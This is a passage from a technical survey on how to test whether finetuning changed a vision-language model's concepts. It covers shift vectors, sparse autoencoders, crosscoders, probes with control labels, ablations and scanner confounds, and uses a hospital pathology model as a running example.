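Matching tells the evaluator which concepts correspond, and a concept shift vector describes how one of them moved. Let $A_k$ be the set of inputs that belong to base concept $u_k$, and let $a_m$ and $b_m$ be the hidden states of input m in the base and finetuned models. The shift is the average movement:

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m)\qquad u_k^{\text{shifted}}=u_k+\alpha\Delta_k$$

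Khayatan and colleagues tested whether adding the shift to a base concept recovers the matching finetuned concept, this time matching concepts one-to-one. They used 14 words, including "dog" and "traffic light". For most of these words, the shifted concepts shared more words with the finetuned concepts than the base concepts did, but the recovery was only partial. Recovery was better in deeper layers and hardly depended on the number of concepts. The best or nearly the best size of shift was α = 1.

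They also measured how consistently a concept's inputs moved by averaging the cosine between each input's movement and the concept's shift $\Delta_k$. Suppose two photographs of buses have hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 2), so their concept is (1, 1). Finetuning moves them by (2, 0) and (2, 2). The shift is (2, 1), the shifted concept is (3, 2), and the consistency is 0.92. If the second photograph had moved by (−1, 0) instead, the shift would be (0.5, 0) and the consistency would be 0.

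Across the concepts for four words, the correlation between consistency and recovery was 0.65 in the colours finetune, 0.58 in the places finetune and 0.45 in the sentiments finetune. Recovery here was the relative gain in cosine similarity to the finetuned concept.

Recovery mostly measures whether the clusters kept their members, which makes these results less surprising. Each concept is the mean of its members, so at α = 1 the shifted concept is exactly the mean of the same inputs' hidden states in the finetuned model. In the example, the two photographs end at (3, 0) and (3, 4), so the shifted concept is (3, 2). If a cluster keeps the same members, as it usually does when they move together, the shifted concept must equal the cluster's new centre. A harder test would compute the shift on half of the images and the finetuned concepts on the other half.

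Consistency is also above zero when inputs move in unrelated directions, because each input's shift contributes to the mean it is compared with. For n such inputs moving equally far, the average cosine with the mean is about 1/√n, or 0.2 for 25 inputs and 0.5 for four. Most published values lie between 0.6 and 0.95, so this effect can't explain them unless the clusters are tiny, but a rare diagnosis with four slides would look moderately consistent by chance.

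The method assumes that concepts are linear directions, so that adding one vector can turn an old concept into a new one. In support, Khayatan and colleagues show that the hidden states for the answers "yes" and "no" separate almost linearly in LLaVA's last layers. They also acknowledge evidence that some features in language models are not linear. The average shift can fail when a concept splits. If finetuning moves adenocarcinomas one way and squamous cell carcinomas the opposite way, the shift of the old "lung tumour" concept can be near zero, even though the model has learned to separate the two.

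### Subtracting the shift that all inputs share

A shift vector for one concept also contains whatever finetuning added to every input. When the training data is narrow, this shared part can be large and easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measures the average shift on unrelated web text, inserts it into a short prompt, and records which words the model predicts next. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the kind of finetuning.

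If the hospital's model behaves like this, every concept will seem to have moved towards pathology, including the concept for "bus". The remedy is to compute the average shift $\Delta_0$ on a control set and subtract it:

$$\Delta_k^{\text{specific}}=\Delta_k-\Delta_0$$

If a tumour concept moved by (2, 1) and the control inputs moved by (2, 0), only the difference, (0, 1), is specific to the concept. In Khayatan and colleagues' places finetune, part of the movement may likewise reflect a general tendency to mention locations.

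The training mix affects the common part too. Adding even one unrelated text for every ten finetuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With this mix, one of the three models also learned the false facts in its training data less well, so a weak trace can mean either that the training was more balanced or that the model learned less from it.

### Following a dictionary through multimodal training

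k-means assigns each input to a single concept, but an image can show a bus, a wet street and a red sign at once. A sparse autoencoder allows several concepts per input. It turns a vector x into a long list of activations f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the activations. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Two autoencoders trained separately would number their features differently, so stage-wise model diffing trains one autoencoder on the base model and then continues training it on the finetuned model. Feature 500 before this second round of training then corresponds to feature 500 after it, unless the training has changed the feature so much that the two no longer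 match.

Naghashyar and colleagues applied this approach to LLaVA-MORE, which adds image input to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They started from published autoencoders for Llama, with over a million features across the layers, and continued training them on 50,000 questions about images. They compared autoencoders trained on different positions by measuring the share of variation each failed to reproduce.

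| Positions used for training | Variation not reproduced |
|---|---|
| Text positions only | 0.5% |
| Image positions only | 3.7% |
| All positions | 3.2% |
| All positions, random starting weights | 5.0% |

The researchers used the text-only dictionaries for the rest of the study because stage-wise diffing assumes that finetuning alters individual features and leaves the others roughly in place. That assumption fits the text positions, where the directions hardly turned, but not the image positions in the early layers. Using only the text positions limits the analysis to about a tenth of all positions, and it may miss changes in how the model processes the image itself.

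The selected features met two criteria. Their directions were among the 25% that turned most, measured by the cosine between the old and new versions, and they were active when the model answered questions about images. About 5% of all features met both. That figure depends on the cut-offs and doesn't estimate how much of the model changed, because the first criterion always selects a quarter of the features, even if none of them turned much. The dictionary's second round of training also included new text, which could have turned some of the directions. Continuing to train the dictionary on the original Llama with the same questions would show how much of the turning came from the text alone.

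To find features for spatial relations, they kept those that activated more often on questions with words like "left" or "behind" than on questions in general. A feature could pass this test just by responding to the word "left", so they replaced the questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and dropped the features that no longer activated. The word "positions" is itself spatial, so this prompt doesn't entirely remove the problem. Finally, they kept only features that were also in the 5%.

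The strongest evidence comes from deleting one feature's direction at a time from the hidden states at text positions, then measuring accuracy on a test of spatial relations and on general yes/no questions.

| Relation the feature responds to | Change on spatial questions | Change on general questions | Change on spatial questions, random features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | −15.5 points | −0.1 | −0.9 |
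| Across from | −12.8 points | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | −11.2 points | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| At the right side of | −10.2 points | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Left of | −9.1 points | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Beside | −8.0 points | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The finetuned model evidently uses these directions. But each feature was tested on the spatial questions that activated it most, so a large effect was more likely than on an ordinary sample of "above" questions. Randomly chosen features are probably inactive on most of those questions, and deleting an inactive feature does little. Deleting other features that are just as active on the same questions would be a fairer control. Some of the samples were also small. The "across from" result is based on 94 questions.

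The experiment also does not show that multimodal training taught the model spatial relations, because Llama may already have used nearly the same direction for the word "above" in plain text. Deleting that direction in Llama as it processes written descriptions of scenes would help determine whether training added a new ability or let an existing one use information from images.

### Concepts in a dual encoder

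A sparse autoencoder can describe a dual encoder's image and text embeddings with a single dictionary. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings of photographs and their captions. Most concepts were active almost exclusively for images or almost exclusively for texts. For example, the image and text concepts for surfboards are separate entries in the dictionary.

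The autoencoder is part of the reason that concepts appear to be specific to images or texts. Many of these concepts lie almost perpendicular to the directions that separate images from texts. But the autoencoder keeps only the strongest activations for each input, so a small, consistent advantage for images can make a concept active for images alone. The dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model has no shared meaning for images and texts.

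Papadimitriou and colleagues measure the link between concepts with a bridge score. If $z_j$ is the activation of concept j for an image, $z'_k$ the activation of concept k for its caption, and $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the two directions, then

$$B_{jk}=\mathbb E[z_j z'_k]\;(d_j\cdot d_k)$$

The score is high when two concepts are active for the same pairs and point in similar directions. For instance, the surfboard image concept links to a group of related descriptions.

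Bridge scores are useful for comparing models because summing $B_{jk}$ over all pairs of concepts gives the mean similarity of matching images and texts, as reconstructed by the autoencoder. Subtracting the same sum for mismatched images and texts gives the margin. If the margin rose after finetuning, an evaluator could therefore list the concept pairs responsible. A rise that came mostly from a link between a gland-shaped image concept and the text concept for adenocarcinoma would be much better evidence that the model had learned pathology than one that came mostly from a link between a pink background and the word "slide".

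In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on CLIP's image patches and compared CLIP with a version adapted by prompt learning. Their form of prompt learning adds trainable vectors to both the image and text encoders, so image embeddings can change.

The activations changed only slightly. Most of the improvement in classification came from mapping existing concepts to the task's classes differently, and little came from additional concepts that distinguished the classes. In the hospital's case, such a model would have learned which of its existing visual patterns go with which diagnosis, without learning to detect new ones.

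However, the design favours this answer. Prompt learning leaves the original weights frozen, which limits how much can change. The dictionary also came from the model before adaptation, so it has no entry for a pattern learned afterwards. Such a pattern would appear as a larger reconstruction error or as an odd mixture of old features. To test whether an old dictionary is still adequate, one can simply check whether the error grows more on domain images than on control images.

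### Linking words to image regions

Attribution methods can also compare models without a dictionary, by identifying which words and which parts of an image produce the similarity between the image and its caption. Ordinary attribution methods give each patch or word a single score, which isn't enough for a dual encoder because the similarity depends on combinations, such as the word "clock" together with the patch that shows the clock. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) derived scores for such combinations in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*.

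Let a be the image, b the caption, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ an uninformative black image and blank text. With f for the model's similarity, the method splits up the quantity

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

which removes whatever the image or the caption would contribute alone. Each term combines one feature of the image with one feature of the text:

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

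Here $J^a_{ki}$ is the sensitivity of output coordinate k to image feature i, averaged along a straight path from the black image to the real one, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the corresponding average for text feature j. Both averages use 50 steps along the path. Summing the terms for each patch-word pair gives a table of patches against words.

The researchers finetuned several CLIP models on captioned photographs with the usual contrastive loss, which gives the models no information about where objects are. For objects with hand-drawn boxes, they then measured what share of the positive attribution for the object's name fell inside the box, and how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside it.

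| Model and test photographs | Attribution inside the box (median), before and after | Highest-scoring patch inside the box, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, COCO | 72.3% → 78.0% | 79.0% → 82.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, Flickr30k | 64.4% → 73.4% | 72.1% → 79.0% |
| CLIP trained on LAION, COCO | 49.4% → 71.1% | 63.3% → 83.2% |
| CLIP trained on LAION, Flickr30k | 38.2% → 54.6% | 52.0% → 61.8% |

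The results by object are the most useful for identifying what changed. Before finetuning, the LAION model placed on average 92% of the attribution for sheep inside the object's bounding box, but only 7% for snowboards. The largest improvements were for horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks. When a photograph contained two named objects, the attribution between one object's name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases before finetuning on COCO and in 70.1% after, so the model also became slightly better at treating mismatches as evidence against a caption. About half of the serious errors examined involved things that usually occur together, such as the objects in a bathroom.

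Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original models had gaps in their knowledge of particular objects. That is plausible for snowboards, but it seems unlikely that a model trained on a huge collection of web images had hardly learned about horses. They tested each finetuned model on the same kind of photographs and captions it was trained on, so part of the gain may come from adapting to the caption style. Testing the COCO model on Flickr30k and the Flickr30k model on COCO would separate the two explanations.

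The attributions are also approximations. The researchers computed them from the second-last layer, where each patch's vector already contains information from other patches, and they warn against treating the scores as guaranteed explanations. The method still suits the hospital, because if a pathologist outlines the tumour on a few hundred held-out slides, the hospital can check whether the similarity to the word "adenocarcinoma" comes from inside the outline or from the edge of the slide.

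### New concepts that are not new

The most tempting result of a concept comparison is a feature that exists only in the finetuned model. A crosscoder looks for such features directly. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, with one activation $f_j$ per concept and two directions, so that

$$h^{\text{base}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}\qquad h^{\text{finetuned}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{finetuned}}$$

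apart from constant terms. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has length zero, the concept appears to be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model, and shows that concepts that seem new after finetuning often aren't. The standard crosscoder adds a penalty of $\lambda f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{finetuned}}\rVert)$ to its loss, which can make an existing concept look new in two ways.

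The first is shrinkage, which can make a concept that is weak in the base model look absent from it. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the finetuned model and 0.1 in the base model, with $f_j$ fixed at 1. For the base model, the crosscoder learns the length d that minimises (0.1 − d)² + λd, which is d = 0.1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.2, this length is zero, while the length for the finetuned model is 0.9.

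The second is decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores a concept shared by both models as two entries, one for each model. The penalty is the same as for storing it once. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a supposedly base-only concept and a supposedly chat-only concept pointing in exactly the same direction.

Their test takes an apparently new concept and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's hidden states:

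$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\lVert\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{finetuned}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Dividing by the same quantity for the finetuned model gives a ratio near 0 for a concept truly specific to the finetuned model and near 1 for one that both models share. This test distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage when applied separately to the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it misses. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only concepts failed the test. The BatchTopK version, which limits the number of active concepts and has no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Similar effects appeared in other language models, including one finetuned on medical knowledge.

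They also tested whether the concepts explain the chat model's behaviour by adding them to the base model's hidden states and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, they took the 3,176 concepts that looked most specific to the chat model. The more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' next-word predictions near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. Even with every concept in the dictionary, 22% of the gap remained near the start and 41% over whole responses, so a list of new concepts doesn't fully describe what finetuning did.

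Even after all these corrections, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that finetuning created from an old concept that is now active for different inputs. The hospital's model may have learned a new concept for glands, or it may be applying its existing concept for rings to them, which is the kind of remapping that Lim and colleagues describe.

Several papers change the crosscoder design. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that standard crosscoders are not sensitive enough to the small shifts that narrow finetuning causes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into shared and model-specific parts. An entry in a model-specific part still needs a test like the one above, because it was assigned to that part whether or not the model had any concepts of its own. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with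 an autoencoder trained only on the difference between the two models' hidden states. Taking the difference removes whatever stayed the same, but it also removes information about what the base model already contained. A harmless rotation of the whole space would also fill the dictionary with differences.

### Unstable dictionaries and uncertain labels

Dictionaries also vary from run to run. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random seed, and matched their 4,096 concepts one to one. The average similarity between matched concepts was 0.16. But 512 of the concepts accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and for those the similarity was 0.92. Common concepts such as "red" or "two women" appeared in every run, while rare ones such as yaks often did not.

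A dictionary trained on general data may not learn a specialised domain's concepts consistently, because the domain's patterns are rare in that data. For example, a dictionary trained on everyday photographs may contain a concept for mitosis in one run and none in the next. Training the dictionary on a mixture with plenty of domain inputs should help, provided the base and finetuned models get the same mixture. It is also best to report only changes that appear with several dictionary seeds. To be convincing, a change also has to hold across different finetuning seeds.

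Concept names are interpretations. In the study by Naghashyar and colleagues, a language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from at most five strongly activating examples. It then had to pick out further examples of the feature from a set that included random questions. The descriptions shown in the paper scored 0.7 to 0.8 out of 1, but random questions are easy to reject, so even a vague description can score well. Adding heatmaps of the relevant image regions typically raised the score by about 0.2 for the same features.

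The images that activate a feature most strongly can mislead a human in the same way. Lim and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responds to the printed word "milk". Someone who saw only photographs of milk cartons would probably have called it a concept for milk. Similarly, a feature that seems to detect tumours might respond to the pen marks that pathologists draw around them. The pathologist who names the features should therefore see weakly activating slides as well as the strongest ones, again without knowing which model each feature came from. Each name can then be tested on new slides that separate the possible meanings, such as tumours without pen marks and pen marks on healthy tissue.

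## Testing whether a changed space means new knowledge

Suppose a pathologist confirms that a direction in the finetuned model responds to dividing cells, which can be a sign of a fast-growing tumour. That direction may still have no effect on the model's diagnosis, and it may respond to something else in slides from another hospital. Saying that the model "has learned pathology" therefore makes several claims, and each needs its own test.

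| Claim | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The embeddings contain the information in a readable form | Train a simple classifier on them, with control labels for comparison | The classifier does just as well on the control labels |
| The model uses the information | Delete or replace it inside the model | The answers stay the same |
| The ability holds for new cases | Test on diagnoses, hospitals or scanners absent from the training data | The improvement over the base model disappears |

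### Linear probes and control labels

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's embeddings while the model stays fixed. If the probe can tell tumours from healthy tissue on new slides, the embeddings contain that distinction in a form that is easy to extract.

With 768 coordinates, a linear probe can usually fit any labels for up to 769 slides, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new slides is informative. Even a probe that is accurate on new slides may be recognising something correlated with the diagnosis, such as tissue type.

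Hewitt and Liang proposed a remedy in 2019, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, called a control task, and subtracts its accuracy:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control labels}}$$

The result depends on how the researcher assigns the random labels. If each slide gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new slides better than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control close to this for small sequence models. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%. This control can catch errors such as test data leaking into the training set, but a probe trained on real labels can easily beat it.

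A control is harder to beat when all inputs that share a recognisable property get the same random label. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a study of text-only models, every occurrence of a word had the same control label, so a probe could succeed by recognising the word. On two tasks about sentence structure, the control labels were easier to predict than the real ones, so selectivity was negative, although it rose steadily as the language model trained. Negative selectivity can mean that the control labels were easy to predict rather than that the information was missing.

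For slides, one could give each combination of scanner and tissue type a random control label, then test the probe on new slides from the same combinations. If the probe reaches 88% accuracy on the diagnosis and 85% on the control labels, it could be getting most of the diagnoses right by recognising the combination.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how a probe can mislead without a control. A nonlinear probe seemed to recover an object's colour from one Llama model's hidden states, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time. With control labels, the figure was 88.2%. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models tested, probably because a few common colours cover most objects.

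Another useful check is to see how well a classifier does without the model's embeddings. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on the surface features of its texts, and *Excess Separability* (2026) requires the strongest classifier that can be built from such features. For slides, the classifier could receive only the colour distribution, sharpness and file size. If it predicts the diagnosis with 80% accuracy, a probe that reaches 85% on the finetuned model is much less impressive.

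A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. The failure shows only that a linear classifier couldn't recover the property at that point in the model, as *Excess Separability* points out.

### When finetuning makes old information easier to read

An encoder can't add diagnostic information that isn't in the slide. Finetuning can make the encoder keep details it used to discard, or make details already in the embeddings easier to extract. Most geometric scores can't show which of these happened.

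Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first is stain strength, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1 whatever the diagnosis. The second is 0.05 for tumours and −0.05 for healthy tissue. Finetuning multiplies the second coordinate by 40 and changes nothing else.

| | Base model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette by diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| ARI, two clusters | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe with enough labels | 100% | 100% |

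K-means divides the slides by stain in the base model and by diagnosis in the finetuned model. This change could be useful in practice, because search and clustering depend on distances. But the base model already encoded the difference between tumours and healthy tissue.

Probes trained on both models with 50, 200, 1,000 and more labelled slides can help test whether finetuning added information. If the base model's probe performs as well as the finetuned model's once there are enough labels, finetuning mostly made existing information easier to read. If a gap remains even with many labels and a nonlinear probe, the finetuned encoder probably keeps information that the base encoder discarded.

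Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that before finetuning, CLIP already had most of what it needed to tell whether two objects in an image were identical. Linear probes on its original embeddings reached 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the kind of object, and finetuning brought accuracy to nearly 100%.

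Finetuning can also make some information harder to extract from the embeddings. Herzog and Wang argue that wide variation within a class is normal for a general model, because the model should represent more than the class. If finetuning pulls all adenocarcinomas together, it may remove differences in grade or surrounding tissue that a pathologist needs. Probing for these differences as well as for the diagnosis would reveal any such loss.

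### Testing whether the model uses the information

In a dual encoder, one can calculate exactly which information affects the choice between two texts. The difference between an image's similarities to texts A and B is

$$x\cdot t_A-x\cdot t_B=x\cdot(t_A-t_B)$$

The component of the image vector x perpendicular to $t_A-t_B$ has no effect on the choice. Suppose all tumour slides have the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6) and all healthy ones have (0.8, 0, −0.6). The text vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for tumour and (0.8, 0.6, 0) for healthy tissue. A probe can read the diagnosis perfectly from the third coordinate of the image vector. But every slide has a similarity of 0.48 to the tumour text and 0.64 to the healthy text, so the model classifies every slide as healthy.

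A multimodal language model has no such simple formula, so researchers delete a direction from the hidden state and measure how the answers change. For a direction w of length 1, they replace the hidden state h with $h-(h\cdot w)w$. The deletion of spatial features in LLaVA-MORE was one such experiment.

If deleting a direction changes the model's answers, a useful control is to check that deleting other directions with as much variation does less damage. If the answers don't change, the model may also have stored the same information in another direction. *Refit the Probe* warns that deleting a single direction is not a test of necessity. Training a new probe after the deletion shows whether the information is still readable.

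In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) combined probes with interventions in a finetuned vision-language model. The model produces several intermediate vectors before it answers a question about an image. Training pushes these vectors towards the embedding of the relevant part of the image, and researchers often treat high cosine similarity to that embedding as a sign of good reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained five variants of the model and tested them on V*Bench, a set of questions about small details in cluttered scenes.

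| Variant in Zhang and colleagues' runs | Cosine with the target | Accuracy | Change when the vectors are set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 points |
| Noise added during training | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 points |
| Target dropped partway through | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 points |
| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 points |
| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 points |

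The variants with the highest cosines were the least accurate. Setting the vectors to zero, adding noise to them or replacing them with those from another question never changed accuracy by much more than four points. The models evidently made little use of the vectors that training had shaped. Probe results supported this conclusion, since probes predicted the answer with 49% to 69% accuracy from the hidden state that produces it, but with only 33% to 42% accuracy from the last intermediate vector.

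The correlation between cosine and accuracy across the five variants was −0.94, but this comes almost entirely from the two staged variants, which are very similar to each other. Among the other three, the correlation is about +0.7. The experiment is good evidence that a high cosine doesn't guarantee a useful vector, but it doesn't establish that a higher cosine makes a model worse.

A model can also use information that probes can't find. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, adding a suitable vector to the hidden states made most of the models name objects' colours with 48% to 90% accuracy, although no probe recovered the colours better than the control did.

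### How a scanner cue can improve every score

Suppose half of a hospital's slides show tumours. Scanner 1 scanned 90% of the tumours and 10% of the healthy tissue, and scanner 2 scanned the rest. In the base model, the positions of the slides are unrelated to the diagnosis or the scanner. Finetuning teaches the model only to recognise the scanner. The finetuned model places slides from scanner 1 next to the text for tumour, and slides from scanner 2 next to the text for healthy tissue, which lies in a perpendicular direction.

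| | Base model | Finetuned, new slides from the same hospital | Finetuned, slides balanced across scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides nearest to the right text | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Margin | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Silhouette by diagnosis | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| ARI, two clusters | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Neighbour purity | 50% | 82% | 50% |

Every score in the middle column improves, although the model has learned nothing about tumours. The slides are new to the model, so memorisation doesn't explain the gain. A control model finetuned on street photographs wouldn't reproduce it. Neither would one finetuned on captions shuffled across all slides, because the shuffling also breaks the link between scanner and diagnosis. A linear probe would predict the diagnosis with 90% accuracy and random labels with 50% accuracy. The scores fall to chance only when each scanner contributes equal numbers of both diagnoses.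 Calculating the scores separately for each scanner would also show that the gain comes from the link between scanner and diagnosis.

Real encoders pick up such cues without finetuning. Ramos and colleagues studied 47 of them. Linear classifiers could identify which of six JPEG compression levels an image had with over 80% accuracy, using embeddings from some vision-language models. In another test, the researchers covered 90% of each photograph, leaving almost nothing to identify the subject by. A classifier could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time using embeddings from most of the vision-language models.

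They then changed the compression so that it either agreed or conflicted with the class. In one example, four of a query image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right class when all images had the same compression. The number rose to eight when only images of the right class shared the query's compression, and fell to two when only images of other classes did.

Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each pair as a query to find the other. Some encoders found it almost every time when the wrong candidates were taken with the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they were taken with the same type as the query. A hospital can run the same test by scanning a few hundred slides on two machines. If a scan's nearest neighbour is often a different slide from the same scanner,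 instead of the same slide from the other scanner, the scanner has too much influence on the embedding.

### New sites, sources and classes

Testing on new slides from the same hospital can't reveal whether the model relies on a cue that all the hospital's slides share. A safer test leaves entire hospitals or scanners out of the finetuning data and compares the finetuned model with the base model on slides from those sources. Leaving out a diagnosis instead tests whether the model learned features that matter beyond the categories in its labels.

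Tartaglini and colleagues' experiment shows how much can depend on such a test. They finetuned CLIP on the same-or-different task with one kind of object, then tested it on unseen objects of four kinds. Guessing gives 50%, and each figure is the median of five training runs.

| Finetuned on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
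| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographed objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

All four models are nearly perfect on the kind of object they trained on. Only the model finetuned on squiggles has learned a rule that works for every kind of object, though one of its five runs did much worse on objects other than squiggles. The model finetuned on coloured shapes also does very well on photographed objects, so its ability would have looked general if those had been the only new objects tested.

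The researchers tested which cue that model used by making images in which the cues conflicted. When two objects had the same colour and texture but different shapes, the model classified them as the same 89% of the time. A model finetuned on plain grey shapes did so only 2% of the time. An equivalent test for pathology would show tumours in the colours typical of healthy slides, and healthy tissue in the colours typical of tumours.

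When a model is tested on slides from new hospitals, the number of hospitals limits the conclusion more than the number of slides does. Ten thousand slides from one new hospital are only one test of whether the model works elsewhere.

### Predicting gains and forgetting from the base model

The base model's geometry can help predict what finetuning will do. Niss, Vogt-Lowell and Tsiligkaridis (2025), in *The Inter-Intra Modal Measure*, propose a score that uses the mean similarity between images and wrong class texts, $\bar s_{\text{non}}$, and the mean similarity between different images, $\bar s_{\text{images}}$:

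$$\text{IIMM}=\frac{\bar s_{\text{non}}+\bar s_{\text{images}}}{2}$$

A high score means the images lie close together and close to texts that don't describe them. For the base model in the circle example, the two averages are 0.33 and 0.95, so the score is 0.64.

The researchers tested this with four dual encoders: CLIP, EVA-02-CLIP, SigLIP and CoCa. They finetuned each one separately on nine classification datasets, including satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. With CLIP, they also compared full finetuning with LoRA, CLIP-Adapter and two methods that train only certain weights inside the encoders. They measured the share of the base model's errors that finetuning removed:

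$$\text{relative gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{finetuned}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{base}}}{1-\text{accuracy}_{\text{base}}}$$

CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT rose from 44.1% to 97.9%, a relative gain of 0.96. On SUN397, a collection of scenes in 397 categories, it rose from 61.3% to 76.0%, a relative gain of 0.38. The rank correlation between the IIMM and the relative gain was 0.95 for CoCa, 0.93 for EVA-02-CLIP, 0.91 for CLIP and 0.88 for SigLIP. These figures first appeared in *Zero-Shot Embeddings Inform Learning and Forgetting with Vision-Language Encoders* (2024), and the supplement to the 2025 paper repeats them.

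Datasets with a high IIMM also tended to cause more forgetting, measured as the average loss of accuracy on the other eight datasets. This relationship was weaker for CLIP than for the other three models. LoRA and BitFit, which trains only the constant terms in the network, caused an especially large amount of forgetting when the IIMM was high. CLIP-Adapter caused less forgetting but also less learning.

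Crowding can plausibly lead to both outcomes. If a model gives all satellite images nearly the same vector, it makes little use of the differences between them, so finetuning has a lot of room to improve it. But finetuning has to make the model much more sensitive to those differences, and the same weights also process everyday photographs. A large change for satellite images is therefore likely to disturb the vectors for photographs too.

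However, nine datasets is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals for the linear correlation run from about 0.8 to 0.99 for full finetuning, and from 0.19 to 0.95 for CLIP-Adapter. The four encoders share the same nine datasets, so their 36 results are not independent tests.

A much simpler predictor, the number of classes in a dataset, works about as well. Ranking the datasets from fewest classes to most gives a rank correlation of 0.92 or 0.93 with the relative gains for all four encoders. Three of the four datasets with the largest gains have ten classes, and SUN397 has the smallest gain. The supplement to *The Inter-Intra Modal Measure* includes a tenth dataset, STL10, that could help separate the explanations but isn't in the published correlations. STL10 has ten classes, but its relative gains are much smaller than those of the other ten-class datasets.

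A high IIMM on the hospital's slides would be a good reason to expect large changes and to test the model on everyday photographs after finetuning. The hospital can't use it to tell whether the model will learn about tumours or about scanners, because the formula doesn't depend on what makes the slides differ.

### Whether embedding changes track later results

*Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues, 2026) looks for measurements that could predict a model's usefulness before labels are available. FinBERT is a text-only Finnish model trained to predict hidden words. The researchers continued this training on about 125,000 samples from pathology reports. Because the reports had no labels, the researchers also trained separate copies on ten public collections of Finnish text, nine of which had labels.

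The study compared each copy with the original FinBERT layer by layer, using CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance. It then trained simple classifiers on the frozen embeddings. With 500 labelled texts, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 7.4 percentage points. Gains were close to zero for news articles that FinBERT had already been trained on.

The amount of change in the embeddings was a poor guide to how much the model learned. Finetuning on film subtitles changed the embeddings a great deal. Finetuning on a collection of Finnish laws changed them least, although the model became much better at predicting hidden words in the laws and the classifier made 13% fewer errors. Across the nine labelled collections, classification gains were strongly related to changes in the first three layers, a more even spread of the embeddings, and clusters that matched the labels better, but not to changes in the later layers.

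Even these relationships may be due to chance. Luisto and colleagues compared 91 measurements with 129 ways of scoring the classifiers, which gives 11,739 correlations, each based on nine points. At a 5% significance level, about 590 would look significant even if nothing were related. The researchers didn't correct for this, and they describe the patterns as hypotheses. They also used only one training seed per collection. The pathology reports had no labels, so the study can't show whether the model became better at pathology.

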